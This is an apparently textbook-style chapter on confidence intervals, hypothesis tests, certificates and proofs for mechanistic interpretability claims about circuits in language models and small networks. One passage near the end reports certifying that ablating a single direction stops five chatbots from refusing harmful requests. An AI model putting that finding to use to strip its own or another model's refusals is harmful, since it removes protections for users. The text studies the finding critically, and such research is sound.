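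## Confidence intervals, tests and certificates for interpretability claims

Even when a paper states exactly what it measured, readers need to know how much the result would change with different prompts. Interpretability papers often report a single score or circuit without any measure of uncertainty. Several researchers have adapted standard statistical tools to provide one.

### How much circuits vary

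*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats circuit discovery as an estimation problem. An edge's effect varies between pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. A search method averages these effects over a dataset, and a selection rule turns the averages into a circuit. A small change in the averages can move an edge across the cut-off and change the circuit.

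They ran EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier, on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and a version of that Llama model trained to follow instructions. The tasks were the name task, subject-verb agreement, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 edges each that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or about 0.54. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. The table shows averages over models and tasks.

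| What changed | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The first row uses the bootstrap, which draws prompts from the original dataset at random, so some appear several times and others not at all. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 such samples and reran the circuit search on each.

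They conclude that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to changes in wording. But a new dataset of the same size should have about as much sampling noise as a resampled one, so noise alone does not explain the gap between the first two rows. The third row also leaves out verb agreement, where circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama model disagreed with the network on about three quarters of prompts under every search setting. The rows are therefore better read separately than ranked.

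Changing the search settings while keeping the data fixed had a larger effect. The next table shows five of the seven settings they tried on the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, and compares each circuit with their reference circuit in the first row. The numbers of shared edges are calculated from the circuit sizes and the Jaccard index.

| Edge score | Averaging | Ablation value | Edges | Error | Jaccard index | Shared edges |
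|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean | 28 | 0.19 | 1.000 | 28 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.20 | 0.571 | 16 |
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 23 | 0.20 | 0.417 | 15 |
| EAP-IG, activations | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 17 | 0.20 | 0.098 | 4 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Corrupted prompt | 10 | 0.20 | 0.086 | 3 |

The circuit in the second row lies entirely inside the reference circuit, so its index of 0.571 reflects only a difference in size. The last two circuits do disagree with the reference, since most of their edges are not in it. All five circuits have nearly the same error, so error gives no reason to prefer one.

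On the name task in the same model, the circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the network on at least 69% of prompts. Instability matters less on this task because none of the circuits reproduces the behaviour well.

Méloux and colleagues also computed exact effects in GPT-2 small, by patching every edge on every prompt, to find out how much of the variation comes from the gradient estimates. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean, while the standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded the mean.

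This variation may reflect real differences in how much an edge matters from sentence to sentence. Averaging over prompts also reduces it. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean, which is small for one edge but enough to reorder edges with similar scores near the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues accept that a few borderline edges may explain some of their results, and that a core set of edges may stay stable while the others change.

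They suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, though they describe this threshold as tentative. A circuit that falls below the threshold does not prove that several circuits are equally valid. More prompts would reduce sampling noise, but would not help if different circuits fit equally well even with unlimited data.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

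The bootstrap measures how much a search result varies. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests of whether an already proposed circuit has the properties of an ideal one. A hypothesis test rejects a null hypothesis if the data would be very unlikely were it true. The paper uses three strict tests and a 5% significance level.

**Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full network are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the network's, this means

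$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac12\right| < \varepsilon,$$

with ε set to 0.1. The researcher counts the inputs on which the circuit scores higher and rejects the null hypothesis if the share is too far outside the range from 40% to 60%.

The null hypothesis of the **independence** test is that the network's scores after the circuit is ablated are independent of the full network's scores. The researcher computes both scores for every input and measures how strongly they depend on each other, including in non-linear ways. The researcher then shuffles one list of scores many times and repeats the measurement each time. If the dependence is stronger in the original lists than in nearly all the shuffled ones, some information about the task remains outside the circuit.

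The **minimality** test checks a circuit for unnecessary edges. For each edge tested, the null hypothesis is that removing it changes the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant edge would, in over 90% of comparisons. For each comparison, the researcher adds a random path to the circuit and removes one of the new edges, repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times depending on the circuit. This assumes that random paths do not matter. After a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested, a single rejection means that the circuit contains an unnecessary edge.

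Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. Two are in transformers that Tracr compiled from programs. Two more are in small transformers, where one circuit continues repeated sequences (induction) and the other completes argument names in the documentation of Python functions. The remaining two are the name-task circuit and a circuit for the year task in GPT-2 small.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
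|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Name task | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year task | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The main results list the Python circuit as minimal, but an appendix says that only the induction and compiled circuits passed.

The induction circuit outperformed its network on 3% of inputs, the year circuit on 7%, the Python circuit on 10% and the name circuit on 24%. These figures depend on the ablation, as Miller and colleagues' measurements of the name circuit show. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that is always slightly worse than its network fails, while one that scores far above the network on half the inputs and far below it on the rest passes. The test does not work for the compiled circuits, because a circuit identical to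 its network never outperforms it. Shi and colleagues count these circuits as passing because they match their networks by design.

A circuit passes each of these tests if the data do *not* reject the null hypothesis, so a small dataset makes passing easier. Suppose a circuit outperforms the network on 2 of 10 inputs. If its true chance of doing so were 60%, the edge of the allowed range, a result at least this far from one half would occur about 18% of the time, so the circuit passes. If it outperforms the network on 20 of 100 inputs, the same calculation gives a tiny probability, so it fails. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real differences, so the induction circuit's passing result on the independence test is weak evidence of independence.

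The more flexible tests avoid this problem because a circuit passes only if the null hypothesis is rejected. In the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits. To pass with 100 random circuits, it must be more faithful than at least 96 of them. The name and year circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the network's edges.

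The test shows that a circuit is not a random selection of edges, which is a much weaker claim than that it is *the* circuit. A random circuit can be very large and still lack one essential connection. The name circuit could lose about 20% of its edges with little effect on its faithfulness, and the year circuit about 50%.

### A claim as an average score

A test gives a yes or no answer, whereas a confidence interval also shows how large an effect could be. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides intervals for a broad class of interpretability claims. He first requires the researcher to choose three things:

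- an input distribution, such as sentences from the 15 name-task templates;
- an intervention distribution, such as restoring a fixed set of heads, or swapping each neuron with a probability of 10%;
- a score between 0 and 1 for each test.

The claim is then about θ, the mean score over both distributions. The same statistics apply to patching, where the score can be the normalised recovery, and to causal abstraction, where it can be whether the network and the algorithm agree after an interchange.

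If a researcher fixes the number of tests *n* in advance and draws them independently, Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval

$$\hat\theta_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat\theta_n$ is the average observed score and δ is the allowed chance of error. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. To get an interval of ±0.05, we need

$$n \ge \frac{3.69}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 738.$$

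An average recovery of 0.90 over 738 tests therefore supports the claim that the true mean lies between 0.85 and 0.95. Halving the width to ±0.025 takes four times as many tests. The formula requires every score to lie between 0 and 1 but assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

Scanning many components requires more tests of each one. Someone who patches all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and reports the best one has 144 chances of a lucky result. A Bonferroni correction lowers δ from 0.05 to 0.05/144, so each head needs 1,732 tests instead of 738 for an interval of the same width.

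### Stopping at any time

Researchers often look at results during an experiment and stop once the results seem clear. This invalidates the fixed-sample interval because each look has up to a 5% chance of error, and the chance that at least one look is misleading grows with the number of looks.

A confidence sequence solves this by providing an interval after every test, with at least a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true mean. Asiaee's simplest version divides the allowed error among the sample sizes:

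$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

These shares add up to δ over all *n*, and each one replaces δ in Hoeffding's formula. After 738 tests, δₙ is about 0.000000056 and the interval is

$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_{738})}{2 \times 738}} \approx \pm 0.109.$$

The freedom to stop at any time thus makes the interval more than twice as wide. Getting back to ±0.05 takes 4,172 tests.

Hoeffding's formula requires this many tests largely because it allows for the worst case, in which scores jump between 0 and 1. If nearly every score is close to 0.97, a few hundred tests should give a much tighter bound. Asiaee therefore also uses betting sequences, which adapt to the observed variation.

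To test whether the mean could be some value *m*, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets against it. After each score $B_t$, the capital is multiplied by

$$1 + \lambda_t(B_t - m),$$

where the gambler chooses the stake $\lambda_t$ before seeing the score. If the true mean is *m*, the bet is fair and the capital has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. When the capital does reach 20, we can rule out *m* with 95% confidence. The interval contains every value that has not been ruled out.

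Suppose every test scores 1 and we want to rule out a mean of 0.90. With a stake of 0.5, each test multiplies the capital by 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05, so the capital reaches 20 after 62 tests. Asiaee's gambler starts with a stake of 0 and learns how much to bet, so it takes 64 tests. The Hoeffding sequence takes 889.

### Certified recovery in GPT-2 small

Asiaee tested sets of 3 to 13 heads on the name task, using normalised recovery as the score. The table shows how many tests were needed to certify a mean recovery of at least 0.90 or 0.95, with a limit of 2,000.

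| Heads | Average recovery | 0.90, Hoeffding | 0.90, betting | 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | Over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | Over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

After 2,000 tests, the Hoeffding intervals were about ±0.070 and the betting intervals about ±0.005. The Hoeffding sequence could not certify 0.95 for any of the sets.

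The smallest set contains only the three name movers, whose clean outputs already depend on what earlier heads compute. The certificate makes their recovery figure more precise, but it does not show that they are a complete explanation.

Asiaee also has to clip each recovery to the range from 0 to 1, which changes the quantity he certifies. If a patch gives a recovery of −0.5 on half the sentences and 0.5 on the rest, the ordinary average is 0, but the clipped average is 0.25. Clipping can therefore hide harmful effects, and it can also lower an average by reducing recoveries above 1 to 1.

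### Searching for failures

A researcher who finds a failure often wants to test similar cases, but a plain average over those tests would make the explanation look worse than it is on the declared distribution. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each score by the intervention's probability under the declared distribution, divided by its probability under the distribution actually used.

Suppose 90% of the declared interventions are mild and never fail, while 10% are severe and fail half the time. The true failure rate is 5%. If a researcher draws 70% of tests from the declared distribution and makes the other 30% severe, severe tests make up 37% of the total, and the raw failure rate is 18.5%. Giving each severe test a weight of 0.10/0.37, or about 0.27, brings the estimate back to 5%.

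The share drawn from the declared distribution limits how large the weights can get, here to 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The researcher may use all earlier results to choose the next intervention, but has to choose it before seeing its score.

Adaptive sampling keeps the estimate valid but does not always reduce the number of tests needed. Asiaee compared it with ordinary sampling on simplified versions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Showing that one version's fidelity was below 0.70 took a median of 88 tests with ordinary sampling and 118 with adaptive sampling guided by earlier failures. Showing that another version's fidelity was at least 0.90 took a median of 1,217 tests with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with adaptive sampling. These medians come from only five runs each, but they suggest that adaptive sampling is more useful for collecting examples of failure than for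 certifying an average.

### The distance to a mechanism that would refute the claim

Asiaee's method shows when a researcher has run enough tests. The preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how many tests a claim requires in principle, and whether any number would be enough.

The number of tests needed to establish a claim depends on the mechanisms that would make it false. For each one, we can calculate how much its results in the planned experiment would differ from those of the actual mechanism. If even the most similar one gives clearly different results, a few tests are enough. If one gives exactly the same results, no number of such tests can establish the claim.

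They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average evidence that one test provides for the true mechanism over a false one. Let θ be the actual mechanism, θ′ a mechanism that falsifies the claim, and $P^a_\theta$ the distribution of results when the researcher performs intervention *a* on θ. The information distance is

$$D^* = \max_w \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^a_\theta \,\Vert\, P^a_{\theta'}\right),$$

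where $w_a$ is the share of tests that use intervention *a*. The infimum picks out the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to distinguish from θ, and the maximum finds the best mix of interventions for doing so.

A certificate, in their sense, is a rule for asserting a claim that has at most a probability α of doing so when the claim is false, however long the experiment runs. If a certificate is sure to assert the true claim eventually, the average number of tests it needs is at least

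$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}.$$

With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3.00, so a distance of 0.01 requires at least about 300 tests on average. Each test adds roughly 0.01 to the logarithm of the odds against the closest false mechanism, and the total must reach ln 20. An adaptive experiment approaches this minimum number of tests as α approaches 0, as He and colleagues prove. At practical error levels, their certificates usually need several times more tests than the minimum.

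For the claim that swapping the outputs of a set of heads changes the answer as predicted more than 90% of the time, the closest false mechanism has a success rate of exactly 90%. If the true rate is 95%, *D\** is about 0.0167 and the minimum is about 180 tests. The minimum rises to about 1,260 tests for a true rate of 92% and about 5,230 for 91%. Near the threshold, halving the gap between the true rate and 90% makes the minimum number of tests about four times as large.

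When the distance is zero, a valid certificate asserts the claim with probability at most α, however much data the researcher collects. The two rules for the name task agree on every template sentence, so the distance between them is zero until the researcher adds a test that distinguishes them. He and colleagues give an example with two networks of four noisy units, one with feedback connections and one without. The networks' outputs have identical distributions at a chosen delay, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 tests.

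### Equally accurate models with different circuits

He and colleagues apply this theory to circuit size, which they define as the smallest number of components whose interchange succeeds at a rate above some threshold. They first trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a string contains an odd number of ones. All 30 were always right, but at a threshold of 0.9, the circuit size was two hidden units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

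They then studied the name task in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture, trained with one recipe but different random seeds. Each test uses two prompts that differ only in the repeated name. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and, at the last token, replaces the outputs of a set of attention heads with their outputs from the other prompt. The interchange succeeds if the model then ranks the other prompt's answer above the original answer.

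For each model, He and colleagues tested every subset of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. The last column shows the median effort needed to certify the size at the 0.9 threshold as an upper limit.

| Model | Accuracy | Best pair | Best three | Size at 0.9 | Size at 0.95 | Tests to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 | 93,916 |
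| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 656 |

GPT-2 small clearly differs from the others, since no pair of its heads comes close to the threshold. The five seeds differ less from one another. Their best pairs succeed between 90.5% and 97.5% of the time, so at a threshold of 0.95 some seeds need two heads and others need three. The threshold also makes size an unstable measure during training. One seed model went from two heads to three and back in the second half of its training, while its accuracy stayed above 97%.

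A three-head circuit in GPT-2 small is compatible with the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found. The three heads (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) are all S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the wrong name. Swapping their outputs reverses the answer while the rest of the model, including the name movers, keeps working. Wang and colleagues instead looked for the heads that could maintain the preference for the correct name after they ablated the others.

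A claim that *some* set of three heads passes a threshold is especially vulnerable to selection, because a researcher may test hundreds of sets and report the best. He et al. simulated this with thresholds half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate, so no set truly passed. Researchers who tested every set on the same 100 prompts would wrongly have announced success 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the rate would still have been 16%.

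Their witness certificate avoids this by averaging the evidence over all candidate sets. As in the betting sequences, the evidence for a single false candidate doesn't tend to grow, so the average doesn't either. One good candidate among *K* is enough to certify the claim if its evidence reaches about 20*K* instead of 20. With 106 candidates, the natural logarithm of the required evidence rises only from 3.0 to about 7.7. The method certified no false claims in 3,600 simulated audits of the language models.

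### Registering claims in advance

He and colleagues also ran their method on seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They tested 16 combinations of model and task, using the name task, recalling a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each combination, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot. They then registered claims of the form "at most *k* heads suffice at this threshold", along with a prediction of how many tests each claim would take.

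They tested 223 claims on new prompts and certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within their 80% prediction interval. Every certified set also passed its threshold on a further validation sample.

The 220 successes are evidence that a pilot can identify claims that will hold up and estimate the resources needed to confirm them. They do not mean that 99% of interpretability claims are true, because the researchers registered a claim only if its best set had beaten the threshold by more than 0.002 in the pilot, and tested it only if the predicted resources fitted their budget.

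The 5% error limit also applies to each claim separately. If all 223 claims had been false, the method could have certified about 11 of them on average. Limiting the chance of even one error across the whole list to 5% would multiply the minimum number of samples needed for each claim by about 2.8. The validation samples make many errors unlikely here, but the certificates alone do not give 95% confidence that every claim on the list is true.

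Proving that no smaller set is enough takes far more work than finding a set that works, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads took between about 113,000 and 331,000 interventions per model and task. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the upper and lower limits were equal, which gave the exact size of the smallest set. Three Qwen2.5 models recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two heads, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models needed three.

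### The score, the prompts and the rivals

A certificate covers the declared score, which may not measure what the claim is about. He et al. certified that removing one direction stops five chatbots from refusing most harmful requests. The chatbots' refusal rates fell from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. An answer counted as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a refusal phrase, so a model that produced nonsense would also have counted as no longer refusing. The certificate supports a claim about refusal phrases, but someone would have to read or score the answers to find out whether the models had become helpful.

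It also covers only the declared distributions. In Asiaee's digit network, one simplified version kept the 256 of 512 hidden neurons whose activations varied most. When he swapped each remaining neuron's value with 10% probability, this version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. At 50% probability, agreement fell to 68.9%. A paper that reported only the first figure would mislead readers about how the simplified network responds to larger changes.

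Even on the declared distribution, an explanation with a high average score can fail consistently on rare inputs. If it always fails on one kind of sentence that makes up 1% of the prompts, and never fails otherwise, its true score is 99%. A confidence interval around that average will not show that the failures are all on one kind of sentence. Guaranteeing that the explanation holds for every input in a set requires a proof rather than a sample.

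Asiaee notes that his method estimates a chosen quantity but does not establish whether an explanation captures the right causal structure. For example, two different algorithms had 100% interchange accuracy in the small exclusive-or network described earlier. More tests of the same kind would certify both with narrower intervals.

Researchers can sometimes rule out alternatives within a limited class. In each of the five seed models, He and colleagues tested all 10,296 pairs of heads and found exactly one that passed the 0.9 threshold. That pair is therefore unique among pairs of heads at the last token, under this intervention and on these prompts. The result does not rule out larger sets, heads at earlier tokens that supply the same information, or a different account of what the two heads compute. The refusal certificates are even more limited. They show only that *some* direction has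 the stated effect, which is compatible with Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that several distinct directions can control refusal.

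## Proofs, verified bounds and heuristic estimates

Random tests can miss many failures. Suppose a network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63, which allows 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, different inputs. If it passes 1,000 random tests without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.3% of inputs, but that could still be about 50,000 inputs.

A proof uses the network's weights and can cover every input in a set. A worst-case proof limits the error on each input, so a single counterexample would refute its conclusion. A proof about an average might guarantee that the network is right on at least 95% of inputs. The network can still fail on some inputs, but the guarantee doesn't depend on a sample of them.

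The simplest way to prove a claim about a network's behavior is to run the network on every input, which is impossible for a language model. Researchers have therefore looked for shorter proofs, proofs that cover only small regions of inputs, and estimates that come without a guarantee.

### Shortening a proof with an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations of a network's mechanism to shorten proofs about its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP layers. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of inputs.

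Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program computes a number from a network's weights, and the argument shows that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

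Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs gives its exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. Adding a fifth number to the sequence would multiply the number of inputs by 64.

The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight, relative to the others, by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

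Because attention takes a weighted average, the proof can skip most sequences. In (5, 20, 63, 40), for example, 63 is the largest number and 40 is the last. The proof checks sequences that contain only 63, 40 and 5, and sequences that contain only 63, 40 and 20. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original, which mixes them. The proof therefore only needs to check combinations of three numbers, so the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

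Even shorter proofs avoid listing combinations of three numbers. They treat parts of the network separately and assume that whatever they leave out takes the most damaging values possible. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. An ordinary ablation inserts zero or a mean instead.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
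| Avoid such combinations | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the direct path from the last number to the output | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Making it another 16 times shorter loses 25 more points.

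The correction for shared variables shows that some of the lost accuracy comes from bounding parts of a network separately when they depend on the same variable. Suppose one part contributes −*y* and another contributes *y* + *z*, where *y* is between 0 and 10 and *z* is −1 or 1. The sum is never below −1. A proof that minimises each part separately uses *y* = 10 for the first and *y* = 0 for the second, which gives a bound of −10 − 1 = −11. If the proof first moves the second part's average over the two values of *z*, which is *y*, into the first part, the *y* terms cancel and the bound is −1. A researcher needs to know that the second part depends mostly on *y* to see that this will help.

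A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee here but cannot make it false, because the argument holds for any weights. In causal scrubbing, by contrast, a wrong hypothesis can get a perfect score when its errors cancel out. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length usually gave tighter guarantees for networks that matched the explanation more closely. But a tight guarantee is evidence of understanding only if the proof is also short, since running every input gives the tightest guarantee without any explanation.

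### Why small errors add up

The main obstacle to a proof is the part of a network that looks like noise. Suppose an explanation leaves 10,000 small errors, each +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1. If they all have the same sign, the total is 100. When the network's right answer leads by 5, an error of 1 wouldn't change the answer. But unless a proof can show that the errors mostly cancel, it has to allow for a total of 100, so it can't guarantee that the right answer stays ahead.

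Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices behind the attention scores. The product of these matrices is very close to one simple pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guaranteed accuracy trivial. They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but they wanted a proof that didn't require that work.

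They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem will be worse in networks with many layers. They checked their approach on 604 more networks with other sequence lengths, but all also had a single attention layer and no MLP layers.

### Circuits with guarantees

Two studies from 2026 use automatic verifiers instead of proofs designed for one network. A verifier takes a region of inputs and computes limits on the network's output for that region. The output never falls outside these limits, but they may be wider than necessary. For example, if *x* is between −1 and 1, a simple verifier gives *x* − *x* a range of −2 to 2, even though it is always 0, because it treats the two terms as unrelated. Better verifiers track how terms are related.

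Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to find circuits in image classifiers. Let *N* be the network, *C* the circuit and α the fixed values that replace all activations outside the circuit. They require

$$\lVert C(z \mid \alpha) - N(z)\rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z,$$

where *Z* contains a set of images and all small changes to them. To check this, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network, give both the same input, and have the verifier limit the difference between their outputs.

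The search removes components one at a time, much as ACDC removes edges. The ordinary version keeps a removal if the outputs stay close on sampled inputs. The verified version keeps it only if the verifier confirms that they stay close throughout *Z*. The table shows averages over about 100 circuits for each dataset. The components are neurons for the digit dataset; for the other datasets, they are convolutional filters, which detect small image patterns.

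| Images | Components, sampled | Sampled circuits that hold throughout *Z* | Components, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits hold throughout *Z*, but only because the search rejects any removal it can't verify. It is more informative that most circuits from the ordinary search, which takes less than a second, fail somewhere close to the images used to find them. A few extra components are enough to prevent this.

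Hadad and colleagues also offer a test that doesn't require choosing between zero and mean ablation. They keep the image fixed and let the activations outside the circuit take any values they could have on inputs in a region. Of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation, 33% to 63% passed this test, depending on the dataset and method.

A search that removes one component at a time may stop too early. Suppose a network's output is the exclusive-or of three components, one of which outputs *b* while the other two both output *a*. The two copies of *a* cancel, so the output is *b*. Removing any one component changes the output, but removing both copies of *a* does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search cannot stop too early if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, and they give conditions on the two regions that guarantee this property. Even then, the search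 may miss a smaller circuit made of different components.

These guarantees cover small changes to particular images, in the standard small networks that researchers use to compare verifiers. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

### Bounds on replacement models

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply a verifier to single layers of language models. They study sparse autoencoders and transcoders, the networks that researchers substitute for parts of a model when they trace circuits through features. A transcoder *T* is δ-equivalent to an MLP layer on a set *H* of activations if

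$$\max_{h \in H}\, \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - T(h)\rVert_\infty \le \delta.$$

The symbol ∞ means that only the largest difference counts, ignoring sign. If the outputs differ by 0.2, −0.7 and 0.4, then δ must be at least 0.7. For a sparse autoencoder, the original activation *h* replaces MLP(*h*).

To choose *H*, Ladner and Althoff paraphrase a sentence in several ways and record the activation at one target word each time. *H* is the smallest box that contains all these activations. They paraphrase at three levels: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word before the target, and having a language model rewrite the sentence.

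They first looked for the point in each box where the 20 most active features overlapped least with those for the original sentence. They tested GPT-2 and four other models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters. With one synonym, the Jaccard index, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.37 for GPT-2's autoencoder to 0.79 for its transcoder. With rewritten sentences, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.54, or about 5 to 14 shared features out of 20.

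These figures probably overstate the effect of paraphrasing. If two paraphrases give the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (1, 0), which neither produced. In the paper's main example, features related to biology disappear from a sentence about culturing a sample. The permitted change is as small as replacing "someone" with "somebody". But the activation without those features came from a search inside the box, and the paper gives no sentence that produces it.

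Changes in the top features also don't prove that a replacement is unfaithful. Ladner and Althoff point out that the original models may be fragile too, and report that the original model's most likely next token changed for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. A good replacement should reflect real changes in the model, so one that showed the same features for every input would be useless even though it was perfectly stable.

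The value of δ avoids this problem because it compares the original and the replacement on the same activation. For GPT-2's autoencoder, the verified bound was typically below 1 at layer 1 but much larger in later layers. Searches for bad cases also found larger errors in those layers, so the larger bounds are not only due to the verifier overestimating the error.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder at layer 6 to reduce its error over the whole box. This lowered the verified limit by about 90%, though its median was still around 50. The number of active features on unaltered sentences fell from 74 to 14, while the error in rebuilding those sentences' activations rose slightly.

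They also calculated which features must stay in the top 20. The verifier gives a range for each feature's activity, and a feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach the bottom of its range. Suppose there were only two top places, and the ranges were 5 to 7 for feature A, 3 to 6 for B and 2 to 4 for C. Only B can reach A's minimum of 5, so A is certain to stay. Both A and C can reach B's minimum of 3, so B might drop out. Even after retraining, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features were certain to stay. The others might also stay, but the proof does not cover them.

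The verifier works on real language models, taking a median of 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. But each result covers one layer and assumes that the layer's input lies in the box. To verify a whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that each layer's possible outputs lie within the box for the next layer. They have not yet shown this, and for GPT-2's layer 6 they estimate that the box is too small by a factor of about five.

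### Presuming independence

A proof has to use the worst case for any unexplained error. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of these errors instead, as in a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center. The proposed estimator would take a network and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess for a quantity such as the network's average output. It would treat quantities as independent until an argument showed how they were related, and revise its guess with each new argument.

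For example, suppose a network computes *X* = *a* + *b* and *Y* = *a* − 0.9*b* and outputs their product. The inputs *a* and *b* are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

1. With no arguments, the estimator presumes that *X* and *Y* are independent. Their means are both 0, so it guesses 0.
2. Someone points out that *X* and *Y* both contain *a*. This adds a covariance of 1, so the guess rises to 1.
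3. Someone else points out that they also share *b*, with opposite signs. This adds −0.9, and the guess falls to 0.1, which is exactly right.

The second guess is worse than the first, although the argument behind it is correct. A heuristic estimate therefore doesn't bound the true value, and someone could push it up or down by choosing which arguments to submit. But it is less pessimistic than a proven bound. Presuming that the 10,000 errors of 0.01 are independent gives a typical total of about 1, compared with 100 in the worst case.

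The Alignment Research Center wants to formalise mechanistic explanations so it can recognise when a new input may lead to anomalous behaviour. A general estimator that could do this for trained networks is still only a proposal.

### Progress on random networks

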